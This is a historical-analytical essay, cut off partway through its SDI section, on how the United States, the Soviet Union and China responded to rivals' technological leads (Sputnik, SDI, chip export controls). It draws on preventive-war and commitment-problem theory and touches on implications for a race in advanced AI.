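# How lagging powers responded to rivals' breakthrough technologies

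## What can a state do when a rival pulls ahead in a technology?

A lagging power is a major state that is behind a rival in a technology, or believes it is, and has to choose how to respond. Three such choices stand out since the Second World War. The United States faced one in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and took the lead in space. The Soviet Union faced one in March 1983, when President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for defences against nuclear missiles, and Soviet leaders faced the prospect of a defence they could not match. China faced one in October 2022, when the US government restricted the sale to China of advanced computer chips and the machines that make them.

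None of the three attacked the leader, which is puzzling on one well-known account of why wars happen. A state that expects to be much weaker in ten years has a reason to fight now, while its chances are still fair, and leaders have sometimes reasoned this way. The historian A. J. P. Taylor held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, a judgement that Fearon cites with some sympathy in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). More recently, Burdette and Demelash ask in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of very capable AI or to deny them to a rival.

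### The range of responses

Force is one option among eight, and a government can pursue several of them at once.

- Racing is building the same kind of capability as the rival, faster or on a larger scale. After Sputnik the United States hurried to put up satellites of its own.
- A countermeasure is a different and usually cheaper capability that cancels the rival's advantage, such as decoy warheads that confuse a missile defence.
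- Indigenization is the replacement of foreign technology with domestic designs, tools and production. China's state funding for its own chip-making equipment is an example.
- Retaliation imposes costs on the rival in another field. In 2023 China placed export licences on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need.
- Espionage takes the rival's work without its consent, as Soviet agents did inside the wartime American atomic bomb project.
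- Negotiation trades limits on the technology for something the rival wants. At Reykjavik in 1986 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear missiles if the United States would confine SDI to the laboratory.
- Acceptance means living with the gap and trimming commitments to fit. Around 1900 Britain stopped trying to match the US Navy in the Americas.
- Force runs from sabotage to war. At the small end, an assassin killed the artillery engineer Gerald Bull in 1990, which disrupted Iraq's attempt to build a "supergun" able to reach Israel; at the large end is the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

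Horowitz's dissertation on how new ways of fighting spread, *The diffusion of military power*, lists adoption, countering, alliance and a drift towards neutrality as possible responses. Alliance and neutrality matter most to states that can rely on a stronger ally or stay out of the rivalry, which major powers are less able to do. Horowitz's account of what governs the choice applies more readily to major powers. The later book of the same name, published in 2010, argues that a state that wants to adopt an innovation needs the money to buy or build it and an organization able to change how it recruits, trains and operates. A government may therefore want to race but be unable to, or be able to buy the hardware but not make the organizational changes it requires.

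Some responses also conflict with each other. The political scientist Karl Mueller gives an example in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Chinese leaders might choose a "fast follower" strategy, letting American firms reach advanced AI first, obtaining the results through espionage, and counting on putting them to better use. A government with that plan has little reason to sabotage the laboratories it is copying from.

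Declining states seem to choose force rarely, although scholars disagree about what they do instead. An essay on Bismarck in Military Strategy Magazine argues that they have usually armed, buying more weapons and conscripting more soldiers. *Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent 2011) compared eighteen cases since 1870 in which a great power was losing ground sharply, and found that the declining power frequently pulled back and that pulling back often worked. A companion policy brief, the Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, describes the usual package as shifting burdens to allies, cutting military spending and personnel, and staying out of armed disputes. The eighteen cases are the better evidence because they were compared systematically, but they concern decline in a state's overall standing. A state that is behind in rockets or chips may be keeping pace or gaining everywhere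 else, in which case it has less reason to retreat and more means to catch up.

### Striking first and fighting sooner

*Striking First*, a study from the research organization RAND (Mueller, Castillo and colleagues, 2006), distinguishes preemptive from preventive attacks by motive. A state attacks preemptively when it believes an enemy's attack is coming and wants to strike first. A preventive attack is a response to a danger that is still growing, made because the attacker would rather fight sooner than later. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the US government blurred the distinction after 2001.

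Israel attacked Egypt and Syria in 1967, believing that its neighbours were about to invade. This is the standard example of preemption and may be the only clear one in a century. Preventive wars are more common, though still infrequent. Germany's leaders in 1914 believed that Russian industry would soon make Russia too strong to defeat, which made them readier to go to war that summer. The American and British governments called the 2003 invasion of Iraq "preemption", but Iraq was not poised to attack anyone, so the war was preventive by the older usage.

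International law accepts a truly preemptive attack as self-defence but usually does not accept a preventive one, which makes prevention more politically damaging. The two also require different knowledge. A government considering preemption can in principle count the forces facing it, but it must also judge whether the enemy really means to use them, which is harder. For prevention, leaders must forecast what a rival will be able to do years from now, and they tend to guess its intentions from general beliefs about its regime or ideology. Such forecasts are sometimes wrong; *Striking First* notes that the Germans of 1914 overestimated how fast Russia was developing.

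Real cases can fall between the two types. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the danger it feared was still distant, but its leaders believed they would soon lose the chance to remove it. They therefore acted with the urgency normally seen in preemption.

The force at issue in the three cases is preventive, because a satellite, a research programme and an export rule are not signs of an imminent attack. Preventive force need not mean war. In the 2025 chapter, Mueller adopts a looser definition of preventive attack that includes cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination and coercive threats as well as missile strikes. This suits technology programmes, because a government may want to wreck a laboratory or scare off its engineers without starting a war.

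### The promise a rising state cannot make

War destroys lives and wealth, so some settlement would nearly always leave both sides better off than fighting. One explanation for why they fail to reach it starts with a power shift, which is a change in what each side could win by fighting and so in what it can demand in peace. Fearon worked out how such a shift can cause a war, and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism underlies several kinds of conflict that scholars had treated separately.

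Suppose one state is weak today but will be strong in five years, while its neighbour is strong today. The neighbour could expect to do well in a war now, so to keep the peace the rising state must offer it at least as much as it would gain by fighting. The rising state can offer part of this immediately by giving way in present disputes. If the coming shift in power is large, though, these concessions will not be enough, and it must also promise not to exploit its strength later. No authority stands above states to enforce that promise, and the neighbour can foresee that the rising state will gain by breaking it once it is strong. Political scientists call this inability to make a binding promise about future behaviour the commitment problem. The neighbour may then attack even though both governments would have preferred a deal.

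Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far in a single step that what the two sides save by avoiding war can't make up for it. If the same shift is spread over decades, they can adjust terms gradually, and neither side ever has enough reason to fight.

On Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an invasion. A stronger Russia after 1914 might never have marched on Vienna or Berlin, but it would have been able to push harder in the Balkans, and Austria-Hungary would have had to give way. Russia could have promised restraint there, but Fearon considers such a promise so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making. The argument does not depend on malice or misunderstanding, because two governments can understand each other's motives perfectly well and still be unable to trust each other.

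A state that falls behind in a technology fears losing one dispute after another to a rival with better missiles, defences or computers. The rival's promises do little to calm this fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which studies how the United States might reassure rivals about advanced AI, gives two reasons. A penalty that would restrain a government today may look trivial to it once it is far more powerful. Leaders and their aims also change, so even a sincere promise may later be broken.

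In principle, a rising state can remove the reason to attack it by giving up or sharing some of the sources of its new strength. Fearon sees an example in the old European custom of "compensation", in which a power that gained territory let its neighbours make matching gains. But some concessions themselves change the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. A state that bargains away a weapons programme or its access to a key machine may face the same problem, because it also gives up leverage in the next negotiation.

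This theory identifies a motive for war, but a motive is often not enough to cause one. Fearon doubts that preventive reasoning by itself produced the First World War, because German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down. The reasoning did make them more willing to risk war. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), ties the strength of the motive to three expectations, all of which leaders can get wrong: how fast their state will decline, how far behind it will end up, and how likely a later war is.

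### The three cases

| Lagging power | What the leader did | When | What the lagging power feared | How far behind it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit | 4 October 1957 | Soviet missiles that could reach American cities; a loss of prestige | About four months to a first satellite; longer in heavy rockets |
| Soviet Union | The United States announced a research programme for missile defence | 23 March 1983 | A shield that would blunt Soviet retaliation and leave the United States freer to strike | No shield existed yet; behind in computing and electronics, roughly level in nuclear missiles |
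| China | The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making tools | 7 October 2022 | Lasting exclusion from the computing power behind advanced AI and modern weapons | Several years in making the best chips, and dependent on foreign tools |

Being behind meant something different in each case. In 1957 the Soviet Union had already put Sputnik in orbit, and anyone with a radio receiver could confirm it. The Strategic Defense Initiative was still a plan, and the Soviet Union lagged in the skills that might one day make it work. China already knew its chipmakers trailed when, in October 2022, the United States cut off supplies that had made the gap bearable.

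In 1957 the United States trailed the Soviet Union in visible achievement more than in overall strength. It had the larger economy, far more nuclear weapons and a long-range bomber force that the Soviet Union could not equal. Sputnik mattered because a rocket that can lift a satellite can also carry a warhead between continents, so the fear was about future Soviet capability. A state in that position has time and money to race, so its restraint is less useful evidence of how a truly weaker power would behave.

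The Chinese case is more complicated because China trailed in chips while its economy and armed forces had been growing for decades. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, discusses the worry that China's economic rise might lead to an armed conflict with the United States. Seen that way, the export controls were an established power's attempt to slow a rising one by economic means, and each government could fear the other's future strength.

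### What three cases without a war can show

All three cases entered the comparison with their outcomes already known, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a technological lead ends in war. Alone, they also cannot show what kept the peace. In all three, both sides had nuclear weapons, the United States was one of the two parties, and the gap lay in one field of technology. Any or none of these shared features might explain the restraint. Distinguishing among these explanations also requires cases in which a state did attack, such as the Osirak strike. *Striking First* has twelve case studies, including attacks that governments launched and attacks that they considered and rejected. However, the prospective attacker in all but one was the United States or Israel.

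The three cases are also a weak test of the commitment problem. The theory predicts war only when the expected shift in power is large and fast compared with the expected losses from fighting. Leaders in 1957, 1983 and 2022 may have kept the peace because they thought the shift too small, too slow or too uncertain, or because they thought war with a nuclear power too destructive whatever the shift. The absence of war fits all of these explanations, but they have very different implications for a future lead in AI.

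The cases support narrower conclusions. A single case is enough to refute the claim that a rival's breakthrough must bring an attack. Together, the cases show what governments did instead and what each response cost. Where the records are open, they may also show whether anyone in government proposed force and why others rejected it. On this question, the American record is much fuller than the Soviet one, and the Chinese record is mostly closed.

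The evidence that lagging powers did not use force is stronger for open war than for sabotage. Sabotage such as a corrupted design file or a damaged machine might never be discovered, whereas nobody could have missed a bombing raid on a Soviet launch site. *Striking First* concedes that it could not study covert attacks that remained secret. The Chinese case is also only four years old and has not ended.

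## How did the United States respond to Sputnik?

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union used an R-7 rocket to put Sputnik, a 184-pound satellite, into orbit. The launch was not a complete surprise, because both superpowers had promised to launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that ran from July 1957 to the end of 1958. But Americans had assumed their own country would be first. On 3 November the Soviet Union launched a second satellite, six times as heavy, with a dog on board.

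### What the launches proved

The R-7 rocket that launched the satellites frightened Americans because it was also an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The satellites themselves were harmless. The Soviet Union had already announced a successful test of the missile, but some American officials had not believed the announcement. After Sputnik, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told the *New York Times* that only the technically ignorant could still doubt it, and he was right about the rocket's power. *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a history of President Dwight Eisenhower's leadership, puts the thrust needed to launch the second satellite at 500,000 pounds or more, enough to send a missile 5,000 miles.

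Besides a powerful rocket, a missile force needs warheads that fit on it, survive the heat of re-entry and land near their targets, as well as missiles built in quantity and crews for the launch sites. The Soviet Union had done little of this in 1957, but Eisenhower and his advisers did not know that in October. According to the same history, Soviet guidance systems lagged behind American ones, and Soviet warheads were still too bulky for the nose cone. The R-7 was so large partly because Soviet engineers could not yet miniaturize their instruments or make lightweight alloys, so they needed extra power to lift their equipment.

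The launches also made American rocketry look weaker than it was. In September 1956 an Army Jupiter-C rocket had climbed 682 miles, high enough to release a satellite. Four days after Sputnik, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told Eisenhower that the Army's Redstone, on which the Jupiter-C was based, could have put a satellite into orbit a year or more earlier. The administration had instead chosen Vanguard, a new Navy rocket with no military purpose. This choice let American scientists share their data with the world and kept satellite work from disrupting the missile programmes, but Vanguard could not be ready before 1958.

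### Alarm and restraint

Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who hoped to become president, called Sputnik further proof of Communist superiority in missiles and blamed Eisenhower's budgets. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon", according to NASA's history of its own origins. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, opened hearings on 25 November and called 73 witnesses. Eisenhower told reporters that the Russians had put "one small ball in the air" and that it did not raise his apprehensions at all. His popularity fell from 79 per cent in January to 57 per cent in November, partly because of a weak economy and the conflict over school integration in Little Rock.

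Historians disagree about how many Americans were frightened. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most Americans never panicked, and that politicians and journalists created the crisis with help from defence firms and from scientists who wanted grants. But the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that on 7 November Eisenhower told the National Security Council (NSC), his main forum for foreign and military policy, that he had received information that day of fear throughout the population. The demand for more spending came from people with power over the budget, whether or not the public was afraid.

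Eisenhower resisted the demand mainly because he expected the contest with the Soviet Union to be long. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records him telling advisers on 4 November that Americans will carry a heavy load for a couple of years but will rarely commit themselves to an indefinite one. Someone had urged him to call for a short spurt of effort, but he thought that would be misleading because the country had to bear the burden until the Soviet system changed from within. He also believed that a state that controlled its economy to arm itself would destroy the way of life it was defending.

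### New programmes and old ones

The United States first set out to put a satellite into orbit. On 8 October Eisenhower asked for an Army rocket as a backup to Vanguard, although the order did not reach the Army's rocket team in Alabama until 8 November. Vanguard exploded on its launch pad on 6 December in front of the press. The Army launched Explorer I, the first American satellite, on 31 January 1958, and by the end of 1960 the United States had put up thirty-one satellites.

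The larger measures followed over the next year. Several of them reorganized or speeded up work that had begun before Sputnik.

| Measure | Date and sum | How new it was |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential science adviser | 7 November 1957 | New post; the advisory committee moved to the White House from another office |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), for military research | 7 February 1958 | New agency; it took over existing military space projects |
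| National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) | Opened 1 October 1958 with about $340 million | New agency; 8,000 of its 8,240 staff came from an older aeronautics body |
| National Defense Education Act | Signed 2 September 1958; about $1 billion over four years | New federal role; planning had begun before Sputnik |
| Long-range missiles | $1.4 billion spent in 1957 | Under way since 1954–55; faster after Sputnik |
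| Missile-warning radar and bomber dispersal | Part of about $1.3 billion in extra funds requested in January 1958 | Partly planned already; faster after Sputnik |
| Reconnaissance satellites | Corona project approved February 1958 | The Air Force had already begun work |

The science adviser was James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He attended cabinet and NSC meetings and became one of Eisenhower's most trusted advisers. In December he reported that many scientists strongly objected to military control of space research, and this helped produce a civilian space agency alongside ARPA. According to NASA's account, Eisenhower still cared little for spectacle. When Republican leaders discussed a shot at the Moon in February 1958, he said he would rather have a good Redstone missile, because the country had no enemies on the Moon.

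The idea for the education act also predated Sputnik. Marion Folsom, the secretary of health, education and welfare, recalled that he and Eisenhower had turned to science and mathematics teaching before the launch because the fight over desegregation had stalled their bill to build classrooms. Sputnik made the new plan easier to pass. Eisenhower was uneasy about bringing the federal government into schools, and by the time he sent the proposal to Congress in January 1958, he was chiefly trying to stop legislators from going further. The plan paid for teacher training, better science courses and graduate fellowships.

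The missile programmes owed least to Sputnik. The government spent only $3 million on missiles in 1953, Eisenhower's first year in office. Eisenhower dated the serious work to 1954 and 1955, when a light enough warhead began to look feasible. In February 1955 an earlier panel under Killian, which had studied the danger of surprise attack, urged the government to give ICBMs the highest priority. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 257th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records that the NSC considered the panel's recommendations in August. Eisenhower granted that priority in September, two years before Sputnik. Wernher von Braun, the German-born engineer who led the Army's rocket work, thought the real delay had come earlier, saying that the United States had no missile programme worth mentioning between 1945 and 1951.

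Quarles told Johnson's hearings that rocket programmes had not accelerated since Sputnik because they did not need to. In private the administration was less relaxed, and on 27 November Quarles attended a long White House discussion about speeding up intermediate-range missiles, which could reach the Soviet Union only from bases near it. In the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation* (1957), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles says that, besides the squadrons promised to Britain, one or two on the European continent by the end of 1959 would meet the diplomatic need. The early missiles therefore served a political purpose as well as a military one, because they reassured allies who had also seen Sputnik pass overhead.

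The Soviet launch helped an American project to photograph the Soviet Union from satellites. No rule settled whether a satellite could cross another country without permission, but Sputnik crossed many borders and no government protested. On 8 October Quarles told Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally" by establishing the freedom of space. (*Eisenhower for Our Time* attributes the remark to Eisenhower.) Eisenhower then asked about the reconnaissance satellite. He had reason to want one, since the U-2 aircraft that photographed Soviet territory violated Soviet airspace, and he admitted that he would regard similar flights over the United States as an act of war.

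### The Gaither report

In the spring of 1957, Eisenhower had asked a panel of outside experts to assess a $40 billion proposal for shelters against nuclear attack. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the panel records that H. Rowan Gaither was its first director and that more than ninety people took part. The panel extended its review from shelters to the whole nuclear balance. Its report reached the National Security Council on 7 November, four days after the second Sputnik. The report remained secret until 1973, and Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production later reprinted it in *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976).

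The panel estimated that Soviet output was a little over a third of American output but growing one and a half times as fast. If present trends continued, Soviet military spending could be double that of the United States within a decade. The most urgent danger was to the bombers of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), on which American deterrence depended. A surprise attack when tensions were low could destroy most of them on the ground, and by 1959 Soviet ICBMs might leave them almost completely exposed. The panel considered the next two years critical and the risk of inaction "unacceptable".

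The Gaither Report proposed two packages for 1959 to 1963. The first, costing $19 billion, would protect and enlarge the striking force. Strategic Air Command would scatter its aircraft over more airfields and be able to launch them within 7 to 22 minutes of a warning. The planned initial force would grow from 80 to 600 ICBMs and from 60 to 240 intermediate-range missiles. The second package, costing $25 billion, would protect civilians with fallout shelters, stronger air defences and missile defences for cities. In the peak year, the two packages together would add nearly $12 billion to a defence budget of about $38 billion.

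Eisenhower agreed that the bombers needed protection, but he disputed the panel's timing. On 4 November he said that aircraft would remain the main means of attack for about five years, that the United States could deliver the greater blow during that time, and that the truly critical period would come afterwards. He gave shelters low priority because he doubted that the country could survive as an organized society if half of its cities and industry were gone. Dulles added that a shelter programme for Americans alone would mean abandoning the European allies. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union had made its largest territorial gains between 1945 and 1950, when American military superiority was greatest. More weapons might therefore do little to win the political contest.

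The panel's best-supported concern was the vulnerability of American bombers, which did not depend on any forecast of Soviet missiles. After the National Security Council meeting, Robert Sprague, who had replaced Gaither as director, told a smaller group that on a recent day relatively few Strategic Air Command (SAC) aircraft could have taken off within the likely warning time. SAC had already begun to correct this. In 1958 the administration worked on keeping bombers on alert and on ways to recall them if an alarm proved false.

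### The missile gap

The panel's weakest claim was that the Soviet Union had "probably surpassed us in ICBM development" and would soon have a force ready to use. Its members admitted that they had too few solid facts about Soviet capabilities, and Snead concludes in *Eisenhower and the Gaither Report* that they relied on their preconceptions as much as on the evidence. The government had largely made the same error. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, compared the report with his own November testimony to the Senate and found almost nothing significant in it about Soviet capabilities that he had not also told the senators (*Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Dulles) to the Executive Secretary*, 1957).

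Eisenhower had better evidence than his critics. U-2 flights had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956, and the pictures showed an ICBM programme in early testing, with no preparations for deployment. *Eisenhower for Our Time* concludes that the Soviet Union was at most a few months ahead. But each flight covered only a strip of a very large country, and pictures of a test site in 1957 could not show how many missiles Soviet factories would produce by 1960, so an honest analyst could accept the photographs and still fear a future missile gap.

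That fear grew after the *Washington Post* published a summary of the Gaither report in December 1957. Officials later estimated that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 ICBMs in the early 1960s, and Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, made the coming "missile gap" an election issue. In early 1960, Eisenhower and General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that if a gap opened in 1961, new American missiles would close it in 1962, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*.

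The first successful Corona satellite returned its film in August 1960, and further flights covered most of the places where Soviet missiles could be. In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate of the Soviet ICBM force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The 1976 foreword by the Joint Committee on Defense Production says the Soviet Union probably had fewer than a dozen operational ICBMs at the time of the Gaither report. If the U-2 evidence is right, it had none. The Soviet Union did not catch up with American ICBM deployments until the late 1960s.

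### Did anyone propose an attack?

American officials debated preventive war most seriously before Sputnik. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device in August 1953, and in September Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum to John Foster Dulles whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the most favourable moment. In 1954 a study group under the Joint Chiefs suggested that the country consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, condemned the idea as contrary to the nation's principles. These proposals closely match the reasoning of the preventive-war theorists, since the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and expected its lead to shrink.

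Joseph Alsop, an influential newspaper columnist, also called for preventive war that year. Paul Nitze, a hawkish former official who later helped write the Gaither report, answered him in a letter of 1 July 1954, described in *America's Cold Warrior*, a study of Nitze's career. Nitze's main objection was that an American first strike might destroy 50 to 75 per cent of Soviet cities at best and would not eliminate the Soviet bombers. At least 150 atomic weapons would be on their way to American targets, and even if defenders shot down half the bombers, the country would lose much of its population and industry. Nitze could not see how this was better than the existing situation. He added that neither the President nor the public would support such a war, and he doubted that American democracy could survive ruling the world after a victory.

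Government policy also rejected preventive war. The *Draft Statement of Policy Prepared by the National Security Council Planning Board* (1954), circulated that December, forecast Soviet ICBMs by about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest. The planners saw no prospect of stopping the growth of Soviet nuclear power except by mutual agreement or large-scale military action, and they wrote that starting such action was not acceptable to the United States or its main allies. The draft called on the United States and its allies to "reject the concept of preventive war" and to avoid anything meant to start one. The version that the NSC adopted in January 1955 kept the rejection.

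One passage, still in brackets because its wording was unsettled, gave two reasons against provoking the Soviet Union. Provocation could cost the government the public support it would need if war came anyway. It could also convince Soviet leaders that the United States was bent on attack, in which case they might feel compelled to strike first. By this reasoning, even open talk of preventive war was dangerous.

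Sputnik might have reopened the question of preventive war, and the Gaither report came close to supplying the argument for it. Its timetable described the United States as able for the moment to make a "decisive" nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. A surprise attack in a quiet period might almost completely disarm the Soviet long-range bomber force. This advantage would pass, and the American position "might never be as strong again". But the report concluded that this could be the best time to "negotiate from strength", and it called for continued efforts to reach a dependable agreement on limiting arms. It did not propose an attack in its main findings or in its recommendations on the striking force.

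What members said in private is harder to establish. The official summary of the small meeting after the NSC session mentions only the slow take-off of SAC bombers and the strength of Soviet air defences. A member may still have raised preventive war, because the summary is brief, an aide wrote a separate memorandum of the meeting, and Dulles discussed the report with Eisenhower again that day. But the summary is consistent with the wider debate inside the government that autumn, which was about how much to spend and how soon. The administration responded to the Soviet missile programme by building up its own forces, although American officials later considered attacking China's much weaker nuclear programme.

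### Was Eisenhower right?

The historian Robert Divine concluded in *The Sputnik Challenge* that Eisenhower's refusal to take hasty or extreme measures "proved fully justified". Later evidence about Soviet missiles strongly supports that view. Divine also thought Eisenhower failed to convince Americans that they were safe. NASA's history is more critical, calling Eisenhower's failure to appreciate the psychological effect of the first satellite his greatest error in the crisis.

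Eisenhower knew about Sputnik's psychological effect but gave it little weight. On 9 October he acknowledged that his advisers had repeatedly mentioned the advantage of being first, and he thought the Soviet Union had probably gained one. He seems to have misjudged the effect at home, where he assumed that a former general's word would be enough to settle a question about weapons. His strongest evidence came from secret U-2 flights. Allen Dulles suggested telling the public that the United States could photograph the Soviet Union from a great height, but Eisenhower refused in order to protect the flights. The secrecy mainly kept Americans from knowing about them, because Soviet radar had tracked the U-2 from the beginning and Moscow had protested privately. But a public announcement would have put Khrushchev under pressure to stop the flights, which were the best way to check whether the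 fears Eisenhower was trying to calm were justified.

The immediate cost of the overestimate was modest. The defence budget rose by about $2 billion, while the Gaither panel wanted $3 billion to $5 billion a year for its first package alone. Some of the money went to things worth having anyway, such as warning radar and bombers that could take off in time. But the Jupiter missiles that the United States hurried to Italy and Turkey were obsolete almost as soon as they were ready. They needed fuelling just before launch and were vulnerable to a first strike. Kennedy secretly agreed to remove those in Turkey to help end the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

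The longer-term effects are more disputed. According to the 1976 foreword, the Gaither report had little immediate effect beyond a slight rise in spending, while Snead, in *The Gaither Committee, Eisenhower, and the Cold War*, credits its recommendations with higher defence budgets and a larger nuclear arsenal. The two judgements are compatible if most of the effect came under Kennedy, who had campaigned partly on the missile gap and kept expanding the missile force after the September 1961 estimate had refuted it. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs. The false forecast cannot account for all of them, since the Air Force had wanted even more, but it had made a large force much easier to justify.

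## How did the Soviet Union respond to the Strategic Defense Initiative?

Once the Soviet Union had caught up in long-range missiles, each country could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. The two governments accepted this, and in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 they agreed to build almost no defences against each other's long-range missiles, so that neither could hope to strike first and escape retaliation. President Reagan wanted something better. In his *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (23 March 1983), he called on scientists to find ways of shooting missiles down in flight, which would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete".

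Reagan warned that a working defence might not come before the end of the century and promised to stay within the ABM Treaty. The programme was given an office in early 1984 and a five-year budget plan, which *The Strategic Defense Initiative in Soviet Planning and Policy* (Lambeth and Lewis, 1988) put at $26 billion.

The Strategic Defense Initiative's designers hoped to attack a missile at every stage of its flight. For the first few minutes, the boost phase, the engines burn brightly and all the warheads are still on board, so a single hit destroys them all. The warheads then separate and coast through space, among any decoys the missile has released, before falling back through the atmosphere. To hit a missile in the boost phase, the United States would need satellites that carried lasers or small interceptor rockets. Much of the Soviet response targeted those satellites.

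### Why a leaky shield was alarming

A missile shield that lets many warheads through is more useful to a country that attacks first than to one that waits. Soviet leaders reasoned this way, and they feared that the Strategic Defense Initiative would threaten their second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces able to survive a first attack and retaliate. Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviet Union has 6,000 warheads and the United States can shoot down 1,000. If the Soviet Union launches all 6,000, then 5,000 arrive. If the United States attacks first and leaves only 1,000 intact, the same shield might stop nearly all of those.

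Four days after Reagan's speech, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, charged in *Pravda* that the plan was a bid for a first-strike capability, according to *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (Hartman, 1983). Hartman, the American ambassador, had not heard so sharp a tone from the top Soviet leader for some time. Reagan had expected the objection and had conceded in the speech that defences paired with offensive weapons could look aggressive. American intelligence analysts applied the same logic to Moscow. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig) quotes their judgement that Soviet leaders would value their own defences chiefly against a weakened American retaliation.

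The Soviet government reacted strongly to SDI even though its scientists soon advised that the system would be hard to build and fairly easy to evade. Lambeth and Lewis stress prestige as a reason. Soviet standing as a superpower rested on missiles, and a defence that made them look obsolete would damage that standing even if it worked badly. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, adds that the Soviets feared the United States might use its satellites to attack targets on the ground, a fear that American officials largely overlooked.

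Soviet officials rarely used the programme's American name. They spoke of "space-strike weapons", which covered devices able to hit targets on Earth as well as missiles in flight. Westwick gives the example of a 25-megawatt laser in orbit that could deliver a kilojoule of energy to each square centimetre of a rising missile. If it could deliver similar energy to the ground, it would set fires and kill people with almost no warning. It would also complicate deterrence, because a government might hesitate to destroy New York in reply to a beam that had burned out the electronics in Moscow. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, wrote in a letter to Reagan that June that lasers could carry out a disarming first strike as well as missiles could, and almost instantly.

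The physics behind this fear was partly sound. In 1985 two American analysts, Albert Latter and Ernest Martinelli, calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could burn down a city in minutes. In March 1986 physicists from the National Academy of Sciences told the State Department that such weapons were feasible but inefficient at starting fires and useless against missile silos, so a country with nuclear missiles would have little reason to use them. Reagan gave Gorbachev a similar assurance that October. Gorbachev had already answered it in his letter, saying that neither side could rely on promises of good intentions and that each would judge a weapon by its capabilities.

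Westwick gives good evidence that the Soviets sincerely feared space-to-ground weapons. Soviet negotiators sought a ban on them throughout the period, and Gorbachev was still raising the issue in May 1988. But this does not show that the fear drove Soviet weapons policy. The Soviet government's 1985 research plan included studies of space-strike weapons, so some Soviet designers also saw them as an opportunity.

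### The war scare of 1983

Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of nuclear war in 1983, but SDI was a small part of the reason. The KGB had been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack since 1981, two years before Reagan announced SDI. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, and in November NATO held a command exercise, Able Archer, in which its staffs practised authorising the use of nuclear weapons. Historians still dispute how seriously Soviet commanders considered that the exercise might be cover for a real attack.

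In 1983, the American weapon that worried Moscow most was the Pershing II, a fast, accurate missile that NATO was about to base in West Germany. In *Mutually Assured Misperception on SDI*, Hoffman found the agendas of more than twenty meetings that the Soviet military-industrial commission held between July and September 1983. Strategic missile defence was not on any of them. Officials did urge the builders of Moscow's missile defence to adapt it against the Pershings. When the first Pershings arrived in November, the Soviet delegation walked out of the arms talks in Geneva.

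In the autumn of 1983 the Soviet Union feared an attack within days, so a Soviet strike in response would have been preemptive. SDI, by contrast, could not threaten the Soviet Union for at least a decade, so any strike against it would have been preventive.

### The decision to imitate

The Soviet response began with an expert review. Soon after Reagan's speech, the military-industrial commission asked a group under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov to assess directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and particle beams. The group concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000. Podvig reconstructed the response step by step from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee, who kept official documents and detailed notes. Hoffman relies on the same papers.

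Velikhov's colleagues could draw on experience with Terra-3, a large laser project for missile defence that the Soviet Union had cancelled in 1978, after years of work, because it could not destroy warheads. But the experts also recommended further research, which the weapons ministries could cite when asking for money. Kataev noticed a similar bias in the intelligence reports. From 1985, about ten cables a day on military and technical matters crossed his desk, and about a third dealt with missile defence. Agents reported that SDI might work because none of them wanted to be the one who had underestimated the threat.

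By then the American programme also looked more serious. It had a budget and an organization, and Reagan had praised it in his second inaugural address in January 1985. His administration was openly discussing whether to abandon the limits of the SALT II arms treaty, which made the whole system of arms control look fragile. On 15 July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took office, the Soviet leadership approved a large research and development package. It did not commit to deploying anything, but it wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case the country decided to build its own layered missile defence.

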